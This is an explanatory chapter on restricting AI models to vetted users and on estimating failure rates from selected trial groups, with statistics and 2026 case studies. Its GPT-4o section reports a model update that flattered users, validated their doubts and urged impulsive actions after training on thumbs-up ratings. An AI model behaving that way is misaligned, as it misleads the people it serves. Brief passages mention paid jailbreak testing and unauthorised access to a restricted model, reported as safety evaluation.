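A company that admits people by fee or by lottery doesn't find out what they want the email agent for. That hardly matters while the agent only drafts replies to Omar's clients, but a version that could write and send 10,000 personalised emails a day would be more useful to a fraudster than to an accountant. Before giving anyone that version, the company could use vetted access, which means checking who they are and what they plan to send.

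The best-known cases of vetted access in 2026 concern cybersecurity. A model that finds flaws in software can be used to repair them or to break in. An attacker and a defender can type the same request, so a filter that checks only the request will either let some attackers through or block some defenders. Vetting gives the provider facts that the request doesn't contain, such as who employs the user and whether a system's owner has agreed to a test.

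### What a provider checks

One example of vetting is Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 6, 2026. Anthropic relaxes its models' safeguards by a different amount in each tier.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
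| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An independent researcher who wants Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs independent evidence that it does this work, such as an accreditation or public credit for a recently discovered flaw. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

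Purpose is harder to check. Applicants describe their own work, and a genuine security firm can employ someone who plans to misuse the access. Anthropic therefore forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion and physical damage. An in-house red team has to confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Anthropic's approval covers only work on the organisation's own systems, so a firm that wants to use Claude for its clients has to apply again.

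Applicants for Red Team Access must declare that they have certain security controls, such as background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. Anthropic seems to rely on the applicant's word for much of this, but its software enforces some of the other rules. For example, if an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 people, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

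The provider needs records of how members use the model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days and log each time a person looks at it. The records help Anthropic recognise an attack spread over many harmless-looking requests. But some organisations are exempt and can use the programme for internal work without Anthropic storing anything. If one of their employees misused the model, Anthropic would have much less evidence to investigate. Anthropic plans to run automatic monitoring on records that these customers keep on their own systems.

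Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. That stops further use, but the member keeps whatever the model has already produced, such as a list of 30 unrepaired flaws.

### Restricted models in 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each restricted a model, or part of one, to defenders. The last column gives the latest known status, with its date if the companies' announcements include one.

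| Model | First group | Stated reason | Condition for widening | Latest position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software | Repairing flaws before attackers have similar models | Safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs | Members moved to Specialized Access from October 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same programme's partners | Too dangerous for general use without cyber safeguards | Consultation with the US government, then a programme open to applications | Its successor, Mythos 5.2, was open to vetted applicants in early December 2026 |
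| GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber features | Unnamed testers who protect critical infrastructure | Risk of misuse for hacking | OpenAI's confidence in the model's "calibration" | Wider defensive access planned, September 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Selected cybersecurity workers | Helping defenders find and fix flaws | Unclear | Restricted at launch |

The list of organisations with access to Mythos Preview grew quickly. In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and announced access for more than 40 other organisations. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more from over 15 countries. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. By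 early December, an individual researcher on the kind of plan that costs $20 a month could apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos models with more safeguards on than in the higher tiers.

Anthropic said it would release such a model to the public only with "highly robust safeguards", and wrote on June 2 that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built them. On June 9 it released Fable 5 to the public and declared the model's safeguards robust enough. A condition that the company can declare unmet and then met a week later is a weak constraint. The change is partly explained by the earlier post's call for safeguards that were both strong and precise, because Anthropic deliberately made Fable's too broad. When a filter detects a request about hacking, or almost anything in biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions,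 but some of those requests were harmless. Vetted access to Mythos is partly a remedy for the defenders whom Fable's filters block.

In its June system card, Anthropic explains why it also restricted biology. Six two-person teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. With Mythos 5, two of the three non-specialist teams produced better plans than all three specialist teams. Six teams are too few to measure the effect well, but the result suggests that lack of expertise may no longer hold back someone with a harmful project.

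Anthropic planned to give vetted biologists Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry filters but with its cyber filters still on. This follows the same principle as the separate flags for the email agent's tools, since a drug researcher doesn't need help with hacking. According to the system card, a well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining the unprotected biology abilities, for example by stealing the model's weights, which would bypass the vetting.

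The general version of OpenAI's Astra will review code and repair flaws but refuses to write a working demonstration of an attack, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A small group of testers got the advanced features first. OpenAI planned to extend access next through Daybreak Blue, one of two tiers for approved defenders that it had introduced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

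An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers include the US government and companies in its trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the companies. It will widen access once it is confident that Astra has "the right calibration", a condition outsiders cannot check. Fortune also reports that OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, so OpenAI stands to profit from deciding that the condition is met. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compared its model with one it calls GPT-6 Cyber, which suggests that OpenAI had a separate cybersecurity version by then.

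Google opened its Fairwind Program to a "trusted group" of Google Cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Buying cloud services from Google does not in itself make an organisation safer than one that buys them from Amazon, though Google may vet its cloud customers carefully.

### Suppliers and contractors

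A small group of outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group worked for Anthropic as an outside contractor. The group had reportedly kept using the model without attacking anyone. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, and it found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The finer details come from Bloomberg's reporting.

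An access group of 50 organisations includes every employee and contractor who can reach the model, both at those organisations and at the provider's suppliers. If each organisation gives 200 people access, and each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 63%. Limiting each organisation to 25 people reduces the chance to about 12%.

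Anthropic's October rules address part of this problem. They limit the number of users in the higher tiers, and organisations that rely on outside testers must have the testing firm apply for its own access. A security firm approved to serve clients can give them finished work that its staff have reviewed, but can't show them the model's raw output. These rules apply to customers, but the reported leak in April came through one of Anthropic's suppliers. A provider has to vet and limit its own contractors at least as strictly as its customers' staff.

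### Objections to a closed list

Restricting a model to chosen defenders leaves all the others with weaker tools. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, understates the first group when it describes Glasswing as limited to a few major technology companies. Even so, the roughly 200 members in June were at most 0.1% of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic expects will need the most advanced tools.

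Restricting access to members can still protect others, because many members make software that others use. If a company that supplies hospitals repairs a flaw, every hospital that installs the new version benefits. Anthropic reported in June that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It also argued that the delay now came from people having to verify, report and repair flaws, rather than from finding them. Adding members would have increased that backlog unless the new members also helped with repairs.

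A provider can also give customers a model's results without giving them direct access to it. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that customers on its Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest repairs. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. An organisation that only receives reports on its own code has far fewer ways to misuse the model than one that can ask it anything. But a customer could upload another company's code and get a list of its weaknesses, so the provider has to check who owns the code.

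A second complaint is that AI companies now decide which security firms get an advantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls selective access a new centre of power in the industry. Glasswing's launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products and gained a tool that smaller rivals lacked. They also included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell access to Claude through their cloud services. The selection of these companies doesn't prove favouritism, because their software runs on a huge number of machines and a provider concerned only with safety might have picked them too.

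Published criteria make favouritism easier to detect. Under Anthropic's October rules, a small testing firm can see what evidence it needs and can reapply seven days after a refusal. Anthropic still decides, though it reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government. In April it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects of this kind, similar to the neutral board that researchers proposed in 2021 for staged releases. OpenAI's secrecy about its testers makes favouritism harder to detect, because a security firm can't find out whether a competitor already has access to Astra's full abilities.

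Selective access also makes a company's claims hard to check. When Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws, it couldn't publish them all without helping attackers. It described some that developers had already fixed, and for many others it published a hash, a number calculated from the text of the report. Once Anthropic releases the text, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the report hasn't changed since April, but the hash doesn't show whether the flaw was serious.

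Independent testers with privileged access can do more than researchers without it. Before Fable's launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that lets a user bypass the model's safeguards. They found none in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Researchers without such access have to rely on what the provider publishes, and the figures can be hard to compare. Anthropic lists a score of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a hacking test and 61% for GPT-6 Cyber, but says in a note that each company's score comes from different tasks. Providers that restrict a model should reserve some places for people whose job is to test the provider's claims, and allow them to publish unfavourable results.

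### Establishing which country a user is in

Limiting a feature to one country requires deciding what "country" means, although it seems simpler than vetting because the software needs only one fact about each user. Suppose Marta, a Spanish citizen who lives in Chicago, is visiting Toronto. Her connection comes from Canada, her bank card from the United States and her passport from Spain. A rule for a US launch would exclude her if it used her connection and admit her if it used her card.

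| What the company checks | What it indicates | How it goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet address | Where the connection seems to start | A VPN, which relays traffic through another country, or a phone that routes its traffic home while its owner travels |
| Payment card or billing address | Where the user banks | The user has moved, or someone else pays |
| Phone number or app-store account | Where the user opened the account | The user kept it after moving |
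| Government ID | Nationality, and sometimes residence | Forgery, or a second nationality that the user doesn't mention |

Checking internet addresses will stop most people abroad from using a feature by accident, but it is a weak defence against anyone who wants to get in, since a VPN is cheap and easy to use. If 20 million people outside the launch country want the feature and 1% of them use a VPN, 200,000 will have it. The company's records will list them as local users, so a fault that affects only Polish emails could appear to come from users in Ohio.

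The company can require users to pass both an address check and a payment check. If 2% of people abroad pass the address check, 3% pass the payment check and the two errors are unrelated, only 0.06% pass both. In practice, the share would be higher because someone determined enough to use a VPN may also borrow a friend's card. Requiring both checks would also exclude more people who should have access, including Marta on her trip to Toronto.

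### Launches limited by law and by safety

Companies limit launches to certain countries for different reasons. OpenAI cited safety when it started Operator in the United States, while Apple blamed Siri's delay in the EU on the bloc's rules about rival assistants. Apple's explanation is specific, but the company objects to those rules and has an interest in making them look harmful.

Meta's security work may explain why Muse came out in September instead of April, but it doesn't explain why the company released it only in the United States. A fault that exposes private photos would be just as harmful in France. The United States has more than 300 million people, so launching a free product nationwide doesn't keep the number of users small. If Meta's main aim had been to contain harm, capping the number of users there would have worked better.

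A one-country launch can make failures easier to handle. The company needs support staff in fewer languages and time zones, deals with fewer regulators and has fewer local services to connect. For the same reasons, it learns little about other places. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's output quality varies by language. The United States has millions of Spanish speakers, so a US trial will reveal some faults in Spanish, but those speakers will mostly ask about American shops, schools and doctors.

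Some faults don't depend on language. If the email agent reads "04/05" in a message from London, it should put the meeting on May 4, but an agent tested only on American mail may choose April 5. Muse can sell a car for its user, but the documents a seller needs differ by country. Expectations of politeness also differ, so a cheerful reply that uses a client's first name may please a client in Texas but offend one in Germany.

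Emergency advice is the most serious gap. An assistant that has learned to give Americans 911 for emergencies and 988 for crisis support needs different numbers for someone in Paris, where the general emergency number is 112. The company should look for such faults before each launch rather than wait for real emergencies to reveal them. Local doctors and crisis workers can write test conversations, and engineers can check every phone number the assistant gives. This takes little effort compared with the harm one wrong answer could cause.

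### The US government's order of June 2026

Governments can also restrict access after a launch. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to keep foreign nationals off both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order. The letter gave no details of the security concern.

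The order restricted access by nationality, but a rule based on internet addresses can only restrict it by location. Such a rule would have admitted Marta in Chicago and excluded an American on holiday in Rome. Anthropic turned both models off for every customer to make sure it complied. In effect, it treated everyone's nationality as unknown and refused access for that reason, just as the email agent's rule list requires a refusal when the country is unknown.

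The order also shows that a limit can fit the risk badly. Anthropic believes the concern was that users could bypass Fable's safeguards. If so, an American criminal could have done that as easily as a foreign one. The order makes more sense if officials were mainly worried about foreign governments, but it also applied to defenders. Ten days earlier, Anthropic had announced new Glasswing partners in more than 15 countries. Cyber Security News reported that the suspension left organisations that defend critical infrastructure without the platform's most advanced tools for finding threats and flaws.

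Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the government's approval, and announced that the export controls had been lifted. It has since released newer versions of both models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises other companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. This is manageable for a vetted programme, whose members already show identification, but the developer of a public assistant would have to collect millions of passports in case a similar order arrives. A thief who broke into that database could do a great deal of harm.

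A company can prepare more cheaply for a sudden government order by keeping an earlier model ready. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so customers who had tested their work on Opus 4.8 could continue with that weaker model. Security teams that depend on a restricted model should practise switching to another, because attacks will continue while the provider negotiates with a government.

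## Estimating general behaviour from a selected group

Suppose 1,000 volunteers each use the email agent for 20 sessions, and it never sends private information to the wrong person. The company expects 10 million public sessions a day and wants to estimate how many leaks would occur. The trial could be misleading because 20,000 sessions are too few to reveal a rare failure, or because the volunteers use the agent differently from the public. Adding more volunteers of the same kind would address only the first problem.

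### What a trial with no failures can rule out

Let p be the chance that the agent leaks something in a session, and assume for now that sessions are independent, so that a leak in one makes a leak in another neither more nor less likely. A single session goes well with probability 1 − p, and n sessions all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were high, a trial with no leaks would be a remarkable piece of luck. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which that luck has only a 5% chance:

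(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

For 20,000 sessions, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.015%, or 1,500 leaks a day at 10 million sessions a day. The real number may be much lower, or even zero, but the trial can't rule out 1,500.

Statisticians call this a 95% upper limit because, if the true rate were any higher, a trial of this size would show at least one leak at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.015%, because that probability also depends on what the company knew about the agent beforehand.

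To bring the limit down to 10 leaks a day, the company would need 3 million sessions without a leak. If the volunteers take a month to complete 20 sessions each, the trial would have to last twelve and a half years. To guard against the agent's worst failures, the company therefore has to rely more on restricting what the agent can reach, which helps even if the trial never revealed the danger.

The rule also assumes that volunteers notice and report every leak. If they report only half, up to 3,000 leaks a day are still possible after a trial with no reports. It also assumes that every session uses the version the company plans to release. If engineers replace the model halfway through, only 10,000 sessions test the new one, which also doubles the limit.

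### Many sessions from the same people

Sessions are not really independent. All of Omar's involve the same clients, the same inbox and the same habit of checking who a reply is going to, so his twentieth session tells the company less than a stranger's first. Survey researchers have this problem when they interview several people in one street, and they correct for it with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

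Here m is the number of sessions per person, and ρ (the intraclass correlation) measures how alike one person's sessions are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than different people's sessions, and 1 if all of a person's sessions turn out the same way. Dividing the total number of sessions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent sessions that would be about as informative.

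If ρ is 0.1, the design effect for 20 sessions each is 2.9. The 20,000 sessions then give as much information as about 6,900 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 4,350 leaks a day. The table shows other ways to collect 20,000 sessions with the same ρ.

| Volunteers | Sessions each | Effective sample | Leaks a day that the trial can't rule out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 200 | 960 | 31,350 |
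| 1,000 | 20 | 6,900 | 4,350 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 10,500 | 2,850 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 | 1,500 |

The company learns more if it spreads the sessions over more people, but this also puts more people at risk, and nobody uses the agent long enough to reveal a harm that builds up over time.

Admitting whole organisations, as the company does with its subscribers, makes clustering worse. If the 1,000 volunteers came from 50 firms, each firm would contribute 400 sessions. Even if ρ within a firm were only 0.02, the limit would be about 13,500 leaks a day.

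This correction is approximate because it applies the design effect, which describes how clustering increases the uncertainty of an average, to the rule of three. The value of ρ is also a guess, because a trial with no leaks can't show whether leaks tend to happen to the same people. The company could estimate ρ from a more common fault, such as a wrong greeting, but leaks may cluster more. For example, one volunteer with two clients called Anna Schmidt might account for most of them.

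When a trial produces failures, the company can estimate the uncertainty in its failure rate from the trial data. It draws users at random from the trial, keeping all of each user's sessions together, recalculates the failure rate, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the rate varies. *Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026) uses this method, a bootstrap clustered by user, to compare how women and men use ChatGPT. The method doesn't work after a trial without failures, because every redrawn set will also contain no failures.

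### Correcting for the wrong mix of users

A more common fault is that the agent replies to everyone on a thread when the user meant to answer one person. Suppose this happens in 0.1% of experienced users' sessions and 1% of novices' sessions, because novices give vaguer instructions. Experienced users account for 95% of sessions in the trial but will account for only 40% after the public launch.

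| Users | Sessions in the trial | Failures | Failure rate | Share of future sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced | 19,000 | 19 | 0.1% | 40% |
| Novices | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 60% |
| All | 20,000 | 29 | 0.145% | 100% |

The failure rate in the trial is 0.145%, but the public's rate would be 0.4 × 0.1% + 0.6 × 1%, or 0.64%. At 10 million sessions a day, the company would expect 14,500 failures and get 64,000. Running the same trial with a million sessions would measure the trial group's failure rate more precisely, but wouldn't bring the estimate closer to the public's rate.

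If the company has recorded which users are novices, it can correct the estimate by reweighting, which means counting each group in proportion to its share of future use. Novices account for 5% of the trial's sessions but will account for 60% of the public's, so each novice session counts 12 times and each experienced session about 0.42 times. The 10 novice failures then count as 120 and the 19 experienced ones as about 8, for a total of about 128 failures in 20,000 sessions, or 0.64%.

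The repaired figure depends heavily on those 10 failures. With a true average of 10, chance alone could easily have produced 5 or 17. The usual 95% range for a count of 10 puts the novices' true rate between about 0.5% and 1.8%, and the public's between about 0.33% and 1.14%. Clustering widens both ranges further, because the 1,000 novice sessions come from only 50 people.

A smaller trial could badly underestimate the public's failure rate. With 2,000 sessions, only 100 would come from novices, and there is about a 37% chance that none of those would fail. Reweighting would then give an estimate of around 0.04%, a sixteenth of the true rate.

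If the trial has no novices, reweighting is impossible, since no weight can turn zero sessions into 60% of the total. The company would know that experienced users contribute 0.04 percentage points to the public's rate, but novices could contribute anywhere from 0 to 60 points. A staff trial has this gap for every kind of person the company doesn't employ. Replaying novices' past conversations with an earlier product may fill part of that gap, but only new sessions will show how novices use the new one.

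Reweighting also assumes that the novices in the trial resemble other novices. Someone who has never used an agent but joins a waitlist for one is probably keener, and perhaps more careful, than someone who finds a new button for it above her inbox. The weights can also go out of date, because the 60% is a forecast.

A better solution is to recruit more novices. If they provided half of the 20,000 sessions, the company would expect 100 novice failures instead of 10, and the range for the public's failure rate would narrow to about 0.53% to 0.77%. But the whole trial would produce about 110 failures instead of 29. Those 81 extra misdirected emails are a reasonable tradeoff for a better estimate if they are embarrassing replies to a whole thread, but not if they leak medical records.

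### How much real users differ

The tenfold gap between novices and experienced users is invented, and the best measured gap is much smaller. In the March edition of its *Economic Index*, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that conversations by people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than those by newer users. The gap fell to about 3 points when Anthropic compared only conversations about the same narrow task, and was about 4 points after it also controlled for model, purpose, language and country.

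Anthropic suggests that people may learn to use Claude better, but acknowledges that the early users were self-selected and that those who gave up on Claude are missing from the data. Either way, a company that tested a feature on long-standing users would underestimate failures among newcomers. A more serious limitation is that Claude judged which conversations succeeded. The overall success rate is also a poor guide to rare, serious faults, for which the gap between long-standing users and newcomers could be larger or smaller.

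Employees differ from customers far more than this, at least in how they use AI. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) compared use of ChatGPT with use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. In June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the output that OpenAI's own workers got from the two products, compared with 63.3% for users at other organisations and 16.5% for people on individual plans. Fewer than 1% of people on individual plans had used Codex in the previous four weeks. A trial of a new chat feature among OpenAI's staff would therefore test it on people who get very little of their output from ChatGPT.

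Johnston and colleagues say that OpenAI's own use isn't representative of a typical organisation, because its workers know the models well, have no limits on how much they use them and learn from each other. They suggest it may instead show what others will do in future. If they are right, a staff trial could predict how people will use a product in its third year better than how they will use it in its first week.

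Volunteers may differ from other users in ways a company doesn't expect. AI tools often attract more men than women, but *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) found that people who took up an optional assistant on a shopping platform were older and more often female than those who ignored it. They also spent more than twice as long logged in. A company that assumed its volunteers were young men and reweighted them accordingly could make its estimate worse.

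Business customers also differ from typical businesses. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that US public companies with ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, were bigger and more valuable than those without it and spent more heavily on research. Within companies that had it, early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones. A failure rate per message would therefore mostly reflect junior staff's use, although a senior manager's misdirected email might do more damage.

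The same model can also do different work in different products. In the January edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude succeeded in 67% of conversations in the Claude app but only 49% of requests through the interface that businesses use to build Claude into their software. Part of the gap may be because app users can correct a poor answer, while the business data contained only single exchanges. Anthropic's June edition (2026) found that a typical chat that produced a blog post or article involved 13 exchanges, but a typical session in its coding agent took a single prompt. Users in a trial of the chat app would therefore have many chances to catch a mistake that the agent's users might see only when the work was finished.

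The app's two success rates and the business ones are also biased because people choose what to ask. Anthropic points out that if people avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail at, the success rate will overstate what Claude can do across all tasks. Similarly, volunteers would make the email agent look better if they kept it away from difficult clients.

Countries with similar summary figures can still use AI for different things. *Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* puts personal use at 55.0% of conversations in Nigeria and 55.4% in Pakistan. Health was a leading personal topic in both, but Nigerians also asked for creative writing and current affairs, while Pakistanis asked for Urdu-English translation and answers to religious questions. A company that matched the two countries on personal use alone would miss these differences. OpenAI's *From asking to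 doing* (2026) reports that 7.8% of ChatGPT messages worldwide involve making or analysing media such as images. In Brazil and Colombia the share is more than 10%, so a fault in image handling would affect people there more often.

The figures a company uses as weights can also have selection bias. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) classified 61.1% of Australian conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share, as related to work. OpenAI's global data put the share at 37.3%. People who share their chats with researchers may differ from other users everywhere, so the gap doesn't show that Australians use ChatGPT more for work than other people do. According to *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), OpenAI's consumer figures also exclude Codex and the products for businesses and schools, and so understate use for work and education.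 For the email agent, the company would do better to take its weights from its own customer records than from either source.

### Early use and harms that build slowly

A trial also samples only a particular period. People may use a new agent more at first because they are curious, or check its work more carefully because they don't trust it yet. These novelty effects wear off, so a rate measured in the first fortnight may not last. For example, as they gained experience, users of Anthropic's coding agent became about twice as likely to let it run without approving each action.

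People's requests also change over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. If the email agent followed this pattern, a four-week trial would include only about half the kinds of task its users would eventually try.

Usage also varies with the time of week and year. In its June edition, Anthropic found that personal conversations rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and that tax questions were eight times as common in mid-April, when US tax returns were due, as on an average day in May. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations in the Claude app, partly because students in some countries were on holiday, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. A company using weights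 from November would therefore have needed new ones by February.

Harms that build up slowly are harder to catch, because the rule of three applies only to users who have been exposed for long enough for the harm to appear. For example, some users might stop reading AI drafts after three months of good ones. A one-month trial would miss this, even with a million users.

If the company extends the trial to three months and 200 of the 1,000 volunteers are still using the agent at the end, n is 200. Even if all 200 still read drafts, the upper limit is 1.5%, or 15,000 of a million long-term users. The 800 who left may have had worse experiences than those who stayed, so the company should ask them why. The company can let a small group keep using the agent for months while it improves other parts of the product. Watching 1,000 people for longer puts fewer people at risk than adding 100,000.

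### Comparing two versions within an access group

If the company mainly wants to know whether a new version of the agent fails less often than the old one, it can run an A/B test, in which software randomly assigns each user to one of the two versions. Careful users, careless users and users with messy inboxes then end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, as do people who differ in ways nobody recorded. If the difference in failure rates is larger than chance would explain, the version is the likely cause.

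Comparing people who chose the agent with people who didn't is much less reliable. In the shopping study, users of the assistant were already more attached to the platform, so the assistant may not have caused their longer visits. To measure the effect of having the agent, a company could admit a random half of its waitlist and compare the two halves. It should include everyone it admitted, even those who never turned the agent on, because leaving them out would bring back the self-selection.

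This requires a list of who could have used the feature. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's engineers, notes that earlier researchers lacked such a list and couldn't cleanly separate adopters from non-adopters. Microsoft could combine its staff records with its usage logs. The email agent's access rules give its company the same information.

Random assignment makes the comparison fair for people in the access group, but the result may not hold for the public. Suppose the new version of the email agent replaces a simple confirmation screen with detailed settings. Experienced users set them up well, and their failure rate falls from 0.1% to 0.05%. Novices find them confusing, and their rate rises from 1% to 1.2%. In the trial, where 95% of sessions come from experienced users, the overall rate falls from 0.145% to about 0.108%, so the new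 version looks better. Among the public, the rate would rise from 0.64% to 0.74%, or 10,000 more failures a day.

The company can protect itself by comparing the versions separately among novices, if it has enough of them. This is difficult when failures are rare, and the company can learn from a small access group which version people prefer much sooner than it can learn which is safer. It would need about 140,000 independent sessions of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting even the overall improvement in the trial. Checking the results repeatedly along the way makes a false alarm more likely.

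### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran an A/B test of a GPT-4o update before releasing it, and people in the test liked the new version. OpenAI later withdrew the update because it flattered ChatGPT's users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

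| Date in 2025 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI began rolling out the update |
| Friday, April 25 | OpenAI completed the rollout |
| Sunday, April 27 | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours |
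| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI published its detailed account |

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training, which teaches a model to produce answers that score well. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

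Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests, which measure a model's answers without live users, generally looked good. Its safety tests concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the tests required before release measured it. Some of the expert testers, who spend a long time talking to each new model, said this one felt slightly off. Others were more concerned about its change in tone. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

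The faults OpenAI describes are in what it measured and how it weighed the results. It says that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. The tests recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used the model. An unusual sample may also have contributed, but OpenAI doesn't describe the users in the A/B test as unrepresentative, or say how many there were or how it chose them.

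A representative sample would probably have given the same result, because many people like answers that agree with them. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up ratings to train the model, so favourable ratings in the test may have shown mainly that the training had worked. The expert testers were far less typical of ChatGPT's users than the people in the A/B test, yet some of them noticed the problem.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user who gives a high rating to praise for a business plan may regret relying on it after resigning a few days later, but the rating records only the first reaction.

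OpenAI admits to one gap in its tests, which had not focused on people who asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It had seen much less of this use a year earlier. The tests were unrepresentative in their choice of questions rather than of people. Giving those users more weight in the A/B test would have helped only if OpenAI had also measured whether the advice was good for them.

Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the experts. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds another possible cause. It quotes Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system message (standing instructions to the model) that had unintended effects. OpenAI doesn't say in its account whether users in the A/B test had the same message. If they didn't, OpenAI tested a somewhat different product from the one it launched.

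OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and improve its offline tests and A/B tests.
- It would give more weight to expert testers' impressions.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.
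- In some cases, it would add an opt-in "alpha" phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback before a launch.

Volunteers in the alpha phase, which is an opt-in preview, would probably be less typical than users chosen at random for an A/B test, but they can explain what is wrong. A volunteer can write that the model praised a plan to stop taking medication, whereas someone in an A/B test can only press thumbs up or down, and may press thumbs up. But volunteers who enjoy the flattery won't complain either, so the company has to ask them about specific faults.

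With enough testers, at least one expert will always feel uneasy about a new version, so blocking the launch each time would be impractical. The company can measure the behaviour that worries the testers before it decides. If they find a model too agreeable, engineers can give the old and new versions the same 500 bad plans and count how many each praises. This takes much less time than a rollback and exposes no users to the new version.

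## Testing on replayed user conversations

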